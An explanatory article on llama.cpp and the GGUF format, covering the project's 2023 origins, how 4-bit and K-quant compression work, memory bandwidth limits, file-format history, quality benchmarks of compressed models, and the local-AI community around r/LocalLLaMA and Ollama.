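# llama.cpp, GGUF and running open AI models at home

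## Running a language model on a laptop, September 2022 to May 2023

llama.cpp is free software that runs large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on laptops, desktop computers and even phones. Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, Bulgaria, published the first version on 10 March 2023, and volunteers have helped to develop it ever since. Most people who run such models at home now download them in GGUF, a file format that the project introduced in August 2023. Before llama.cpp, using a capable language model nearly always meant sending text to a company's servers, because the models were too big for the machines people owned.

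### Weights, tokens and the memory problem

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A "7B" model has about 7 billion of them. Inference means running the finished model to produce output, without changing the weights. Local inference is inference on a machine the user controls.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The llama.cpp README of 12 May 2023, published with *ggml : remove bit shuffling* (Gerganov and Walter, 2023), shows a sample run in which the word "Building" becomes two tokens, "Build" and "ing". To write, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary (32,000 in this case). The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

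A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights. People often call such models "open source", but that term comes from software and also requires a licence that lets people use, study, change and share the work for any purpose. For AI, many people would add that the developer has to disclose the training code and a good deal about the data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, objected when Meta called its Llama 2 models open source, because Meta's licence forbids some uses. llama.cpp itself is open source, under the permissive MIT licence, but many of the models people run with it are only open-weight.

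The weights have to be in working memory while the model runs. Their size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Developers usually distribute weights as 16-bit numbers, or 2 bytes each, so 7 billion of them take 14 GB, which leaves almost nothing for the operating system on a laptop with 16 GB. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, would take 350 GB. The programmer and blogger Willison (2023) pointed out in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that models of that size usually needed several data-centre graphics chips at $8,000 or more apiece. Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes it less exact. At 4.5 bits each, 7 billion weights take about 3.9 GB.

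### From ggml to llama.cpp

In September 2022, as he told the podcast The Changelog the following March, Gerganov was writing ggml, a small C library for tensor algebra, the arithmetic on large grids of numbers that makes up a neural network. He had not set out to run chatbots and was, in his own word, a "non-believer" in AI at the time. His inspiration was LibNC, a similar library by the programmer Fabrice Bellard. He wanted ggml to use several processor cores efficiently and to control memory very strictly. *ggml 101* (Tang, 2023) explains that a ggml program reserves one pool of memory at the start and places all its tensors there, so it can release everything at once.

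As a test, Gerganov used ggml to run GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and posted the result online to almost no interest. A day or two later OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser, and he found that he had already written about 90% of the code it needed. His version, whisper.cpp, ran on an ordinary processor without a graphics card or a Python installation. One of the podcast's hosts had needed about 20 hours to transcribe an episode on his Mac with OpenAI's own code, while whisper.cpp took four or five minutes. Gerganov warned that such comparisons were not entirely fair, because by default his program used a method of choosing words that needed less computation. The host said he might also have set up the original badly.

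Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. In Meta's tests, the 13B version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks despite being less than a tenth of its size. Meta gave the weights only to researchers, whose applications it considered case by case, and its terms prohibited commercial use. On 3 March someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and the same day a user proposed adding the link to Meta's own code repository. Meta began sending takedown requests on 6 March. The hosting site Hugging Face complied, but the weights stayed in circulation.

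Willison (2026) recalled in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* that Meta's code required Nvidia hardware, so the weights alone were of little use to someone with a laptop. Gerganov estimated that with 4-bit quantisation the largest LLaMA would need about 40 GB of memory, less than some MacBooks had. He had already added experimental 4-bit code to ggml for Whisper, and LLaMA's design closely resembled that of GPT-J, an earlier open model for which ggml had a working example. On Friday 10 March, after coming home from work, he modified that example.

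In the first README of llama.cpp, Georgi Gerganov wrote that the program was "hacked in an evening - I have no idea if it works correctly". Only the 7B model worked, there was no Windows version, and he suspected mistakes in the code that splits text into tokens. The output started coherently but usually got worse after 30 or 40 tokens. He did not yet know how much quantisation reduced the quality of the output.

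Other people had it running within hours. *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp* (Willison, 2023) describes running it on an expensive machine, but reports from much cheaper hardware followed over the same weekend and on the following Monday.

| Machine | Model | Speed | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac with Apple's own processor | 7B | 54.5 ms per token (about 18 tokens a second) | Gerganov, 10 March |
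| M2 MacBook Pro, 64 GB | 7B, then 13B | not given | Willison, 11 March |
| Raspberry Pi 4, 4 GB | 7B | about 10 seconds per token | Artem Andreenko, 12 March |
| Pixel 6 phone | size not given | 26 seconds per token | Anish Thite, 13 March |

A 100-word answer takes more than 20 minutes at the Raspberry Pi's pace. The log in the first README shows the program reserving about 4.5 GB for the 7B model, more than the board's total memory, so part of the delay was probably from moving weights to and from the storage card. Hackaday (2023) gave a rule of thumb that anything with more than 4 GB of memory could run LLaMA. That is about right for getting the smallest model to start, but the model may still be too slow to use.

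Willison wrote that he was running a "GPT-3 class" model on his laptop. The comparison was based on Meta's benchmarks for the uncompressed 13B model, and nobody had yet measured how compressing it to 4 bits affected its performance. LLaMA had also been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. In the May README, a sample from the 7B model starts with ten steps for building a website and ends by repeating the same few sentences about hosting. Gerganov told The Changelog that he found Whisper much more useful than LLaMA.

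The project never supplied the weights. Its README told users to request access from Meta, and by May it also warned that the maintainers would immediately delete any link to a model download.

### How Q4_0 fits a weight into four bits

Gerganov's 4-bit scheme is called Q4_0. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so there is no room for a number like 0.33. The program stores a small integer in its place and keeps one scale, the size of a single step, for each block of 32 weights. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, gives the formal version: each weight w becomes an integer q between −8 and 7, and the program restores it as s times q, where s is the scale. In the code as it stood in May 2023, the steps are these:

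1. Take 32 neighbouring weights and find the one farthest from zero.
2. Divide that weight by −8. The result is s.
3. Divide every weight in the block by s and round to the nearest integer, with 7 as the maximum.
4. Store the 32 integers, two to a byte, together with s.

Suppose the weight farthest from zero is −0.80, so s is 0.1. Take four weights from the block: −0.80, 0.33, −0.12 and 0.06. Dividing by s gives −8, 3.3, −1.2 and 0.6, which round to −8, 3, −1 and 1. When the program needs the weights again, it multiplies these integers by 0.1 and gets −0.80, 0.30, −0.10 and 0.10. Rounding changes a weight by at most half a step, or 0.05, but that can be a large fraction of a small weight, as when 0.06 becomes 0.10. The error can be larger near the top of the range. A weight of 0.79 would round to 8, but the largest integer that fits is 7, so the weight returns as 0.70.

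Small blocks matter because a single outlier sets the scale for every weight in its block. If the block also contained a weight of 8.0, each step would be 1.0 wide, and the same four weights would be decoded as −1, 0, 0 and 0. With blocks of 32, an outlier makes only the other 31 weights less precise.

At first the scheme did not use −8, so it used only 15 of the 16 possible values. llama.cpp's *ggml : use full range for Q4_0 and Q4_2 quantization* changed this by keeping the sign of the weight with the largest magnitude, so that this weight always maps to −8. If the weight is positive, the scale is negative. Files made before the change still worked.

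Each block holds 32 × 4 = 128 bits of integers and a 16-bit scale, 144 bits in all, which is 4.5 bits per weight. The original version was wider. It stored the scale as a 32-bit number, which made 5.0 bits per weight, and Gerganov's estimate of 40 GB for the 65B model fits that figure. On 19 May 2023 the developers halved the scale in llama.cpp's *ggml : use F16 instead of F32 in Q4_0, Q4_1, Q8_0*, and the 7B file shrank from 4.0 to 3.5 GB. (The file is smaller than the 3.9 GB of the round-number sum because LLaMA-7B really has 6.7 billion weights, and because the project counts a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes.)

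The shorter scale caused no measurable loss of quality. The developers judged this by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a test text, here a set of Wikipedia articles; lower is better. The 7B model in Q4_0 scored 6.1565 both before and after the change, against 5.9066 with 16-bit weights. The 13B model in Q4_0 scored 5.3860. A user with 8 GB to spare could therefore run a 4-bit 13B model that predicted text better than the 16-bit 7B model, from a file about half as large. Perplexity is a narrow test, but these results suggest that the bigger model with coarser weights was the better choice.

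### Why a smaller file is also faster

Quantised models run faster as well, and the reason is memory traffic. To produce one token the processor has to use every weight in the model, and since the weights are far too large for the small, fast memory on the chip itself, it fetches all of them from main memory each time. That sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

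A laptop with 100 GB/s of memory bandwidth can generate at most about 25 tokens a second with a 3.9 GB model, and about 7 with a 14 GB model.

In August 2023 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, explained why laptops ran language models so much better than people had expected. His comment, which Willison reproduces in *28 posts tagged “llama-cpp”*, compared Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip, with a MacBook M2. The A100 can do about 200 times as much arithmetic, but its memory is only about 20 times as fast (1,935 GB/s against 100). When one person is generating one stream of text, the arithmetic units mostly sit idle, so the laptop should be about 20 times slower, not 200.

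When the program reads a prompt, it already has all the tokens, so it can process them in batches and use each weight many times per fetch. Arithmetic speed therefore matters more than it does when generating text. This is why, according to the May README, faster matrix libraries could speed up the processing of long prompts but did not speed up ordinary generation.

The developers' measurements of LLaMA-7B on a MacBook with an M1 Pro chip show how far the bandwidth rule holds. F16 is the uncompressed 16-bit version of the model, and Q5_0 and Q8_0 are 5-bit and 8-bit formats similar to Q4_0.

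| Format | Bits per weight | File size | Time per token, 4 threads | Time per token, 8 threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 | 16.0 | 13.0 GB | 127 ms | 122 ms |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 6.7 GB | 72 ms | 67 ms |
| Q5_0 | 5.5 | 4.3 GB | 76 ms | 52 ms |
| Q4_0 | 4.5 | 3.5 GB | 55 ms | 43 ms |

A Q4_0 file is 27% of the size of the F16 file, and with eight threads it takes 35% of the time per token. This is most of the gain that the rule predicts, but not all of it, because the processor also has to unpack the integers. The rule gives an upper limit on speed, and a machine using few threads may run well below it. With four threads, Q5_0 was slower than Q8_0, although its file was a third smaller. The shorter scale introduced on 19 May made Q4_0 files about a tenth smaller and barely changed their speed.

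This calculation is still useful for judging a computer. In April 2026 Willison got about 25 tokens a second from a 16.8 GB file, which implies memory bandwidth of at least 430 GB/s. Mixture-of-experts models can run faster than their file size suggests because they use only a fraction of their weights for each token.

### Memory mapping

Loading the weights from disk was a separate problem. The early loader read the file in pieces and copied each one into place in memory, which for models in several parts meant hundreds of thousands of small copies at every start. In the spring of 2023 a group of volunteers replaced it with memory mapping, which operating systems have long used to load programs. The operating system makes the file appear at an address in memory and fetches each part from disk when the program first uses it, so the program copies nothing. The parts also stay in the system's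 file cache after the program closes, so they are already in memory at the next start.

Justine (2023), one of the volunteers, reported loading "100x faster using half as much memory". The memory saving comes from no longer holding one copy of the model in the cache and another in the program. The hundredfold speedup must apply to restarting the program, because on a first run the computer still has to read the whole file from disk, as a model like LLaMA uses all its weights straight away. In either case, the user has to wait while the model processes the prompt.

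A first attempt kept the old file format and gained only 18%, because it still copied data internally. For the full benefit, the bytes on disk had to have exactly the same layout as in the program's memory. A contributor known as Slaren noticed that the 7B model needed no new format, so its users got the faster loading first. The larger models came in several parts (eight for 65B), with individual tensors split across them. Justine rewrote the conversion tool to combine the parts into one file, which was 38 GB for the 65B model. llama.cpp still maps its model files into memory in 2026, as Kurt describes.

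The change meant people had to convert their existing files. They had to do it again on 12 May, when the developers rearranged the 4-bit and 5-bit formats, and once more a week later for the shorter scale. Three breaks in two months were a burden for people with 38 GB files, and avoiding more of them was a main purpose of GGUF.

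## Compressing models further and the GGUF file format, from June 2023

Q4_0 spaces its 16 levels on both sides of zero, so some go unused when the weights in a block lie mostly on one side. In June 2023 llama.cpp added K-quants, a family of schemes that use 2 to 6 bits per weight. They fit the levels to the weights more closely and use more bits for the parts of a model that need them. The change, *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations*, lists the developer Iwan Kawrakow and Georgi Gerganov as co-authors. Two months later the project replaced its file format with GGUF.

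### How K-quants work

K-quants came as source code, with no paper. The first formal description that Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, knew of was their own, which they needed for a study of tampered models. The program takes 256 weights at a time, a "super-block", and divides them into sub-blocks: eight of 32 weights in the 4-bit and 5-bit schemes, and sixteen of 16 weights in the others. It restores each weight from a small integer q:

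weight ≈ q × scale + offset

Only the 2-bit, 4-bit and 5-bit schemes have an offset. If the weights in a sub-block run from −0.10 to 0.65, Q4_0 would put its levels 0.081 apart, and most of the negative levels would go unused. With an offset, the 16 levels cover exactly that range and are 0.05 apart.

For each super-block the program does the following:

1. It gives each weight an importance that depends on its size. In the 2-bit scheme this is the square of the weight, so errors in large weights count for more.
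2. In each sub-block, it starts with a simple scale and offset taken from the range of the weights.
3. It changes the scale slightly, rounds the weights to integers, and calculates which scale and offset fit those integers best. It does this several times, looking for the smallest error.
4. It rounds the scales and offsets themselves to small integers, with one shared constant for all the scales in the super-block and another for all the offsets.
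5. It rounds the weights again, using the rounded scales and offsets.

The calculation in step 3 is a weighted linear regression. The integers qᵢ are fixed, and the program looks for the scale and offset that minimise

Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − (qᵢ × scale + offset))²

where xᵢ are the original weights and wᵢ their importances. Take four equally important weights, −0.10, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.50, with the integers 0 to 3. Levels spread evenly from the smallest weight to the largest are −0.10, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, so the outer weights are exact and the inner two are off by 0.04 each. The regression keeps the scale at 0.2 and moves the offset to −0.08. Now all four weights are off by 0.02, and the sum of squared errors is half what it was.

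Step 4 keeps the files small. In the 4-bit scheme, Q4_K, each scale and each offset takes 6 bits. The software company Modular gives the layout of a super-block in its reference page *block_Q4_K*:

| Contents | Bytes |
|---|---|
| 256 integers of 4 bits | 128 |
| 8 scales and 8 offsets of 6 bits | 12 |
| 2 shared constants of 16 bits | 4 |
| Total | 144 |

That is 1,152 bits for 256 weights, or 4.5 bits each, the same as Q4_0. For every 32 weights, Q4_K stores a scale, an offset and a share of the two constants in the 16 bits that Q4_0 uses for its scale alone.

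The letters S, M and L at the end of a name like Q4_K_M stand for small, medium and large. Egashira and colleagues explain that these letters indicate how much of the model gets more bits than the number in the name. A Q3_K_S file uses the 3-bit scheme for almost all layers, while larger Q3_K files keep several layers at 5 or 6 bits.

Early speed tests in the notes for llama.cpp's change fit the bandwidth rule well on an ordinary desktop processor. Q5_K files were about 22% larger than Q4_K files and ran about 20% slower, while Q6_K files were 44% larger and ran 40% slower. On ARM processors, however, Q3_K was at first 22% slower than Q4_K despite its smaller size, because unpacking it took more work.

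### Using sample text to decide what matters

The original K-quants base a weight's importance on the weight alone. But the model multiplies each weight by an incoming number, so an error in the weight changes the result more when that number is large. If the weight is off by e and the incoming number is a, the result is off by e × a. The average squared error in the result is therefore e² times the average of a².

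An importance matrix is a table of such averages. A tool in llama.cpp collects them by running the uncompressed model on a sample text, and the quantisation program can then use them instead of its own estimates of importance. Importance matrices work with both K-quants and i-quants, a later family with names such as IQ2_XS and IQ4_XS that relies more heavily on sample text. Egashira and colleagues describe i-quants as minimising the difference between the original and compressed models' intermediate results.

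Kawrakow co-wrote *ggml : make i-quants work with super-blocks of 64 (CPU,Metal)*, which llama.cpp merged on 28 February 2024. In *Add importance matrix calculation to non-CPU back-ends*, he wrote, under the name ikawrakow, that many people wanted to try different sample texts, but that experiments were slow because the importance matrix tool ran only on the CPU.

A model calibrated on English prose might lose more of its ability in code or other languages. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, says it chose its sample text to cover coding, chat and several languages. According to the *GGUF quantization guide*, importance matrices help most at 3 bits or fewer, and i-quants make smaller files than K-quants but run more slowly on ordinary processors.

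### Why GGUF replaced the older formats

The compatibility breaks of spring 2023 came from changes in how llama.cpp stored weights, but new kinds of model caused a different problem. The official GGUF specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, lists GGML, GGMF and GGJT as earlier formats. All three stored a model's settings, such as the number of layers, as a list of numbers without labels, so a program had to know in advance what each position meant.

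If a new model needed another setting, developers had to add it to the end of the list, and existing files no longer matched the new list. The files also did not identify the model's architecture (its internal design), so a program could not give a sensible error message when it did not support that architecture. Every architecture also needed its own conversion script.

To solve this, a developer known as philpax proposed in *ggml : unified file format* that each setting have a name and a type, so that a program could look up the settings it needs and ignore the rest. philpax also wanted everything in one file, so that nobody would need to download extra pieces, and asked for a converter for existing models. philpax hoped this would be the last such change.

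A GGUF file has these parts, in this order:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identifier | The four letters GGUF |
| Version | A 4-byte number, now 3 |
| Counts | The number of tensors and the number of metadata entries, 8 bytes each |
| Metadata | Named settings, such as the architecture, the licence and the full list of tokens |
| Tensor list | The name, dimensions, number format and position of each tensor |
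| Weights | The tensors themselves, after some padding |

The metadata can include a chat template, which describes how to format a conversation for the model. The tensor list gives a number format for each tensor, so a Q4_K_M file can mix 4-bit and 6-bit tensors. The padding makes every tensor start at a multiple of a fixed number of bytes, normally 32, so that the program can use memory mapping. Very large models can still be split into several numbered files.

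philpax's hope has mostly come true. Version 2 of the format made room for larger counts, and version 3 added support for computers that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order. A few number formats have since disappeared, including three variants of Q4_0, but the basic layout is still that of 2023.

Even with GGUF, someone has to write code in llama.cpp before a new architecture will run. ggml mentions a possible extension that would remove this step by storing the model's whole sequence of calculations in the file, but the developers have not settled how to do it.

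Transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face that many researchers use, has also been able to open GGUF files since May 2024, but it originally unpacked the weights to full size, so a 4-bit model took as much memory as the original. *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* (Sun, 2026) announced on 22 September 2026 that the library could run these files efficiently. *Hugging Face Transformers, 이제 GGUF 가중치도 지원하여 바로 불러와 실행 가능* (PyTorchKR, 2026) explains that the new version leaves the weights packed and uses ggml's code for the arithmetic. At first this worked only for Qwen3.5-type models on Macs with Apple's own processors. On a MacBook Pro with an M2 Max chip, Transformers came close to llama.cpp's speed.

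### What compression costs in quality

It is hard to judge a compressed model by trying a few prompts. During the work on K-quants, the 2-bit code for graphics cards had a bug, but the 7B model's answers still looked reasonable. The bug became apparent only when larger models produced nonsense.

Kurt made a more systematic comparison in January 2026. He compressed one model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 13 llama.cpp schemes and ran each version through five benchmarks, which covered grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), common sense, following instructions, general knowledge and truthfulness. The table shows nine of the schemes and the 16-bit original, with bits per weight worked out from the file sizes.

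| Scheme | Bits per weight | Average score | Maths score | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 | 16.0 | 69.47 | 77.63 | 7.32 | 2.83 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 69.41 | 77.48 | 7.33 | 5.03 |
| Q6_K | 6.6 | 69.23 | 78.17 | 7.35 | 6.33 |
| Q5_0 | 5.6 | 69.92 | 79.08 | 7.43 | 6.66 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 | 69.15 | 77.41 | 7.56 | 5.12 |
| Q4_K_S | 4.7 | 69.17 | 77.33 | 7.62 | 4.65 |
| Q4_0 | 4.6 | 67.98 | 75.66 | 7.74 | 4.36 |
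| Q3_K_L | 4.3 | 68.78 | 74.07 | 7.81 | 7.93 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.0 | 68.07 | 73.16 | 7.96 | 6.52 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.6 | 65.49 | 68.31 | 8.96 | 9.91 |

Q4_K_M made the file 69% smaller and lowered the average score by a third of a point. Q3_K_S made it 77% smaller and lowered the score by four points. Most of that loss came from maths (more than nine points), instruction-following (five) and general knowledge (four). Scores for common sense and truthfulness hardly changed. Keeping some layers at higher precision, as Q3_K_L does, recovered nearly six of the nine points lost in maths and added about two-thirds of a bit per weight.

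A Q4_K_M file averages 4.9 bits per weight. Kurt gives about 4.5, but that is the figure for the Q4_K scheme alone, and some layers in the file keep more bits. For the 4B version of Qwen3.5, the average is 5.2, based on the sizes PyTorchKR lists (2.74 GB, against 8.42 GB for the 16-bit original). The real file size is therefore a more reliable guide to whether a model will fit than the scheme's bits per weight.

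Q5_0 scored higher than the original, but Kurt notes that this may be noise, and it very likely is. The GSM8K test has 1,319 questions, so a score near 77% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and differences of a point or two between schemes mean little. The drop at Q3_K_S is far too large to be chance.

Kurt argues that perplexity is not enough for choosing a scheme, since three 5-bit versions had the same perplexity of 7.43 but their maths scores ranged from 75.66 to 79.08. *New quantization types IQ2_K, IQ3_K, IQ4_K, IQ5_K*, a post in Kawrakow's own later version of llama.cpp, argues instead that the usual benchmarks are less sensitive to compression than perplexity and take much longer to run. The post is more convincing for small differences, because much of the spread among the 5-bit versions could be noise. Perplexity rises steadily down the table, while the benchmark scores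 vary erratically. But benchmarks are still necessary, because a rise in perplexity from 7.32 to 8.96 does not show that the model will fail at maths and keep its common sense.

The speeds in the last column are a poor guide to home use. Q4_K_M generated tokens 1.8 times as fast as the original, while the bandwidth rule predicts about 3.3 times. Q5_0 also ran faster than Q4_0, despite its larger file. Kurt used a server with two Intel processors and 96 cores, yet it produced fewer than three tokens a second with the 16-bit model. In 2023, the MacBook with an M1 Pro chip had produced about eight with a slightly smaller one. Something other than memory bandwidth was evidently limiting the server's speed.

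All these scores are for one fairly small model, and compression can affect other models differently. The same post on new quantisation types reports a much higher compression error for Llama-3.1-70B than for Llama-2-70B, an older model of the same size. Models that write out long chains of reasoning may be at greater risk, since an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Kurt cites 2025 work by Ruikang Liu and colleagues, who found that very low precision was especially risky for multi-step reasoning.

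Unsloth has tested its own files for larger and newer models by counting how often the compressed model's first choice of next token matches the original's. A 6.2 GB file of Qwen3.8-27B, labelled "1-bit" but actually about 1.8 bits per weight, matched about 72% of the time. A heavily compressed Kimi K3, a far larger model, matched about 79% of the time. A different token is not always worse, but when more than a quarter differ, as with the Qwen file, the two models' texts will soon diverge. Unsloth calls the measure weak because it checks only one prediction at a time, and has added a test that compares 32 tokens in a row on 300 prompts outside its sample text. Unsloth is also a seller comparing its own work with its rivals', and agreement with the original does not directly measure how well a model solves problems.

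### Fitting larger models into a home computer

Even at 4 or 5 bits, many models are too big for the memory on a graphics card, which is much faster than a computer's main memory but usually smaller. A language model is a stack of layers that run one after another, so llama.cpp can put some of them on the card and leave the rest in main memory.

The gain depends on how many layers fit on the card. In a test from June 2023, a card had room for 32 of the 80 layers of the 65B LLaMA at 2 bits. llama.cpp's developers measured about 330 ms per token, compared with 470 ms on the main processor alone. The 48 layers left in main memory account for about 282 ms of that (48/80 of 470), so a faster card holding the same 32 layers could not have brought the time below that. The 30B model fitted completely on the card and took 56 ms per token.

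The conversation also takes up memory. For every token so far, each layer of the model uses two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which the program stores in the KV cache to avoid recalculating them. In Llama-3.1-8B, each set has 1,024 numbers and there are 32 layers, which makes 65,536 numbers per token, or 131 KB at 16 bits per number. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, the cache takes 17 GB, more than three times the size of the Q4_K_M file.

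Most chats are far shorter than that, but long documents and coding tasks can fill a large part of it. Bevenius (2026) announced version 1.0.0 of llama.cpp on 13 November 2026 in *llama.cpp v1.0.0*. This version added an option to store the cache in FP8, an 8-bit number format, which halves the cache's size. Prakash (2026) writes in *Local AI Weekly #11* that the loss of quality is usually small, but gives no measurements.

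Mixture-of-experts models reduce the reading instead of the storage. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and for each token a selector picks a few of them. A model with 35 billion weights might use only 3 billion for any one token. At 4.9 bits per weight, the arithmetic is:

- memory for the whole model: 35 billion × 4.9 ÷ 8 ≈ 21 GB
- weights read per token: 3 billion × 4.9 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.8 GB

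On a laptop with 100 GB/s of memory bandwidth, the mixture-of-experts model can generate at most about 54 tokens a second, compared with 5 for an ordinary model with 35 billion weights. The mixture-of-experts model still needs the full 21 GB, because the selector may pick any of the experts for the next token. The speedup is smaller for long prompts, because different tokens in a batch use different experts, so the program reads most of the weights.

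These models suit computers with plenty of main memory and a modest graphics card. The parts that every token uses can go on the card, while the experts stay in main memory, where the program reads only a few at a time. Version 1.0.0 also added a main-memory cache for experts, which Prakash says helps with large models that do not fit entirely on the card.

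## The community, its tools and its values, 2023 to 2026

People who run a model at home usually depend on companies and volunteers for both the GGUF file and the llama.cpp-based program that runs it. Since February 2026, the leaders of llama.cpp have worked for Hugging Face, which also hosts most of the GGUF files.

### How a new model reaches a home computer

A new model usually goes through four steps:

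1. Its maker publishes the weights, normally on Hugging Face.
2. If its architecture is new, a programmer writes support for it in llama.cpp.
3. Somebody converts the weights to GGUF, compresses them to several sizes and uploads the results.
4. A user picks a size that fits in memory, and a program downloads the file and runs it.

By November 2026 llama.cpp supported more than 150 model architecture variants, according to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026). Some impatient users run the unfinished code for a new variant while developers are still reviewing it.

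In 2023 one volunteer, Tom Jobbins, did much of the work of compressing models and sharing them online. Under the name TheBloke, he uploaded compressed versions of thousands of models until he stopped in January 2024. Unsloth, other volunteers, the llama.cpp team and some model makers now do this work.

Volunteers sometimes extend models too. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) examines r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum about running open-weight models. One member released a model called WizardVicunaLM but could not afford to train larger versions. Others donated computing time, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, and shared them in several compressed formats.

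With so many people involved, mistakes can enter between a model's maker and its user. One thread in the study was about a bug in converting Llama 3 to GGUF. Lee and colleagues recommend that makers test their models with the common home programs before release and publish benchmark scores for the compressed versions, so that volunteers spend less time on repairs.

llama.cpp can do the last step by itself. The instructions from ggml-org, the project's account on the code-sharing site GitHub, include a single command that downloads a GGUF file from Hugging Face and runs the model. llama.cpp can also act as a server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so software written for OpenAI's models can use a local one instead.

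Many people prefer a program that hides these commands. LM Studio, a free but closed-source desktop application from May 2023, lets users search for models and chat with them in a window. Ollama, from July 2023, downloads and starts a model with one short command. KoboldCpp is a modified copy of llama.cpp that a forum member started because updates to the original kept breaking things. llamafile, from Mozilla.ai, can combine llama.cpp and a model's weights in one executable file, as *llamafile Reloaded* describes.

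The number of people who use these tools is hard to estimate. In October 2024 Hugging Face counted about 45,000 public GGUF models on its site. In March 2025 Meta announced that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads. By September 2026 Hugging Face had more than 3 million models of all kinds and more than 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, by Nvidia's chief executive (Huang, 2026).

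None of these figures measures how many people run models at home. Many GGUF uploads are the same model compressed by different people, one user may download several sizes, and companies' servers fetch models automatically. The 45,000 uploads show that GGUF became a standard way to share models within 14 months of its introduction. They are weaker evidence that llama.cpp caused open-weight models to spread, because companies also run these models in data centres with other software. llama.cpp's contribution is clearest on machines without an Nvidia card, where Meta's original LLaMA code could not run.

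### The dispute over Ollama

Ollama started as a layer on top of llama.cpp, and many users came to know it better than llama.cpp itself. In 2024 people complained on its GitHub page that its downloads left out llama.cpp's copyright notice, which the MIT licence requires in every copy. They also thought a line near the end of Ollama's README gave too little credit to llama.cpp, which did most of the computing.

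The second complaint is about manners, since the MIT licence lets anyone build a business on the code without paying for it or advertising its source, as long as the notice stays in. Ollama's developers had named llama.cpp and Gerganov in that line, and had done their own work on installation, downloads and packaging. In May 2025 they announced their own engine for models that accept images as well as text, saying it had become hard to support such models the way they wanted through llama.cpp. The new engine still used ggml for its arithmetic, so Ollama continued to depend on Gerganov's project.

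In August 2025 Ollama also began selling access to models on its own servers. It said many new open-weight models were too big for home computers, and it promised not to keep users' data. Ollama was right about the size, since a model with a trillion weights takes about 560 GB even at 4.5 bits per weight. Critics objected that a program people had chosen for local use was now steering them to the cloud. Prompts to a hosted model leave the user's computer, so users have to trust Ollama's promise as they would any other provider's.

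### What members of r/LocalLLaMA want

Lee and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, written between 10 March 2023 and 30 January 2025. Software sorted the posts into 56 topics. The researchers chose 23 of these, plus some posts that fitted no topic. They then picked posts from the most-discussed threads to read closely. They report analysing 134 posts and 2,270 comments, though they give 124 posts in their sample statistics. One researcher labelled the remarks by theme, and the team discussed the labels in regular meetings.

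| Theme | Number of labels | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Open source | 314 | regulation, ease of use, the meaning of the term |
| Tinkering | 284 | building tools, learning by experiment |
| Cost | 144 | comparison with paid services |
| Privacy | 129 | sensitive data, private conversations |
| Business | 114 | why companies release weights |
| Data | 66 | licences, languages |
| Role-play | 42 | mostly in favour of it |
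| Censorship | 34 | objections to models that refuse requests |

The researchers chose topics about openness and adoption for this part of the study, which helps explain why open source comes first, so the counts cannot show how common each motive is among users. Tinkering is still prominent, although people usually recommend local models for their privacy. One member had a local model sort his news feeds by his interests before he opened them.

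Control was another recurring motive. A model file on the user's own disk stays the same, while a company can change a hosted model without warning. One member complained that such a change had broken his work. Other members wanted to keep code or personal data away from American companies, and one used a local model in therapy, where patients' privacy mattered. Some disliked models that refuse requests and preferred "uncensored" versions for horror stories or erotic role-play.

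Members reached opposite conclusions about whether running models at home saved money. One estimated that processing 8 billion tokens at home took $20 of electricity, while the cheapest online service would charge $400. Another estimated that a laptop with Apple's M4 chip would have to run a 13B model non-stop for six years to recoup its price in savings over using OpenAI's model.

Both can be right, because the first figure leaves out the price of the computer and is for batch processing, which is much faster. At 25 tokens a second, a good speed for one conversation, 8 billion tokens would take about ten years. Local models are therefore cheapest for people who already own the hardware and have large jobs that can run in batches.

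Members also disagreed about what "open" should mean. Some were strict and wanted the training data and code as well as the weights, so that others could rebuild the model. Others were strict in a different way and reasoned from software licences. They compared weights to a program's icons, which users may replace with their own, and concluded that open code for running the model was enough. Pragmatists cared mainly about what they could do with a release. Few of them could afford to retrain a large model, so one called its source "economically useless" and valued the weights more. They also thought the commercial limits in Meta's licence would never affect most people.

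The pragmatic view fits how people use llama.cpp, which needs only the weights and some settings. But this view does not address the Open Source Initiative's objection that Meta's licence forbids some uses. Lee and colleagues found that members knew about these shortcomings and accepted them, which means that few were misled.

The main deterrents to running models at home were difficult installation and weaker models. One person gave up on Ollama because it had no Windows version and needed a terminal, calling the experience a "usability nightmare". Ollama has had a Windows version since February 2024. A Finnish speaker knew of only about one open-weight model that was good at Finnish, and it had more than 300 billion weights. Members often found online services cheaper for very long texts.

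The study describes enthusiasts in busy threads. The sample's threads had 5,647 commenters, about 9% of everyone who commented on the forum in that period. The study misses people who use LM Studio without posting about it. Most of the models that people run at home in late 2026 also came out after the study's data end.

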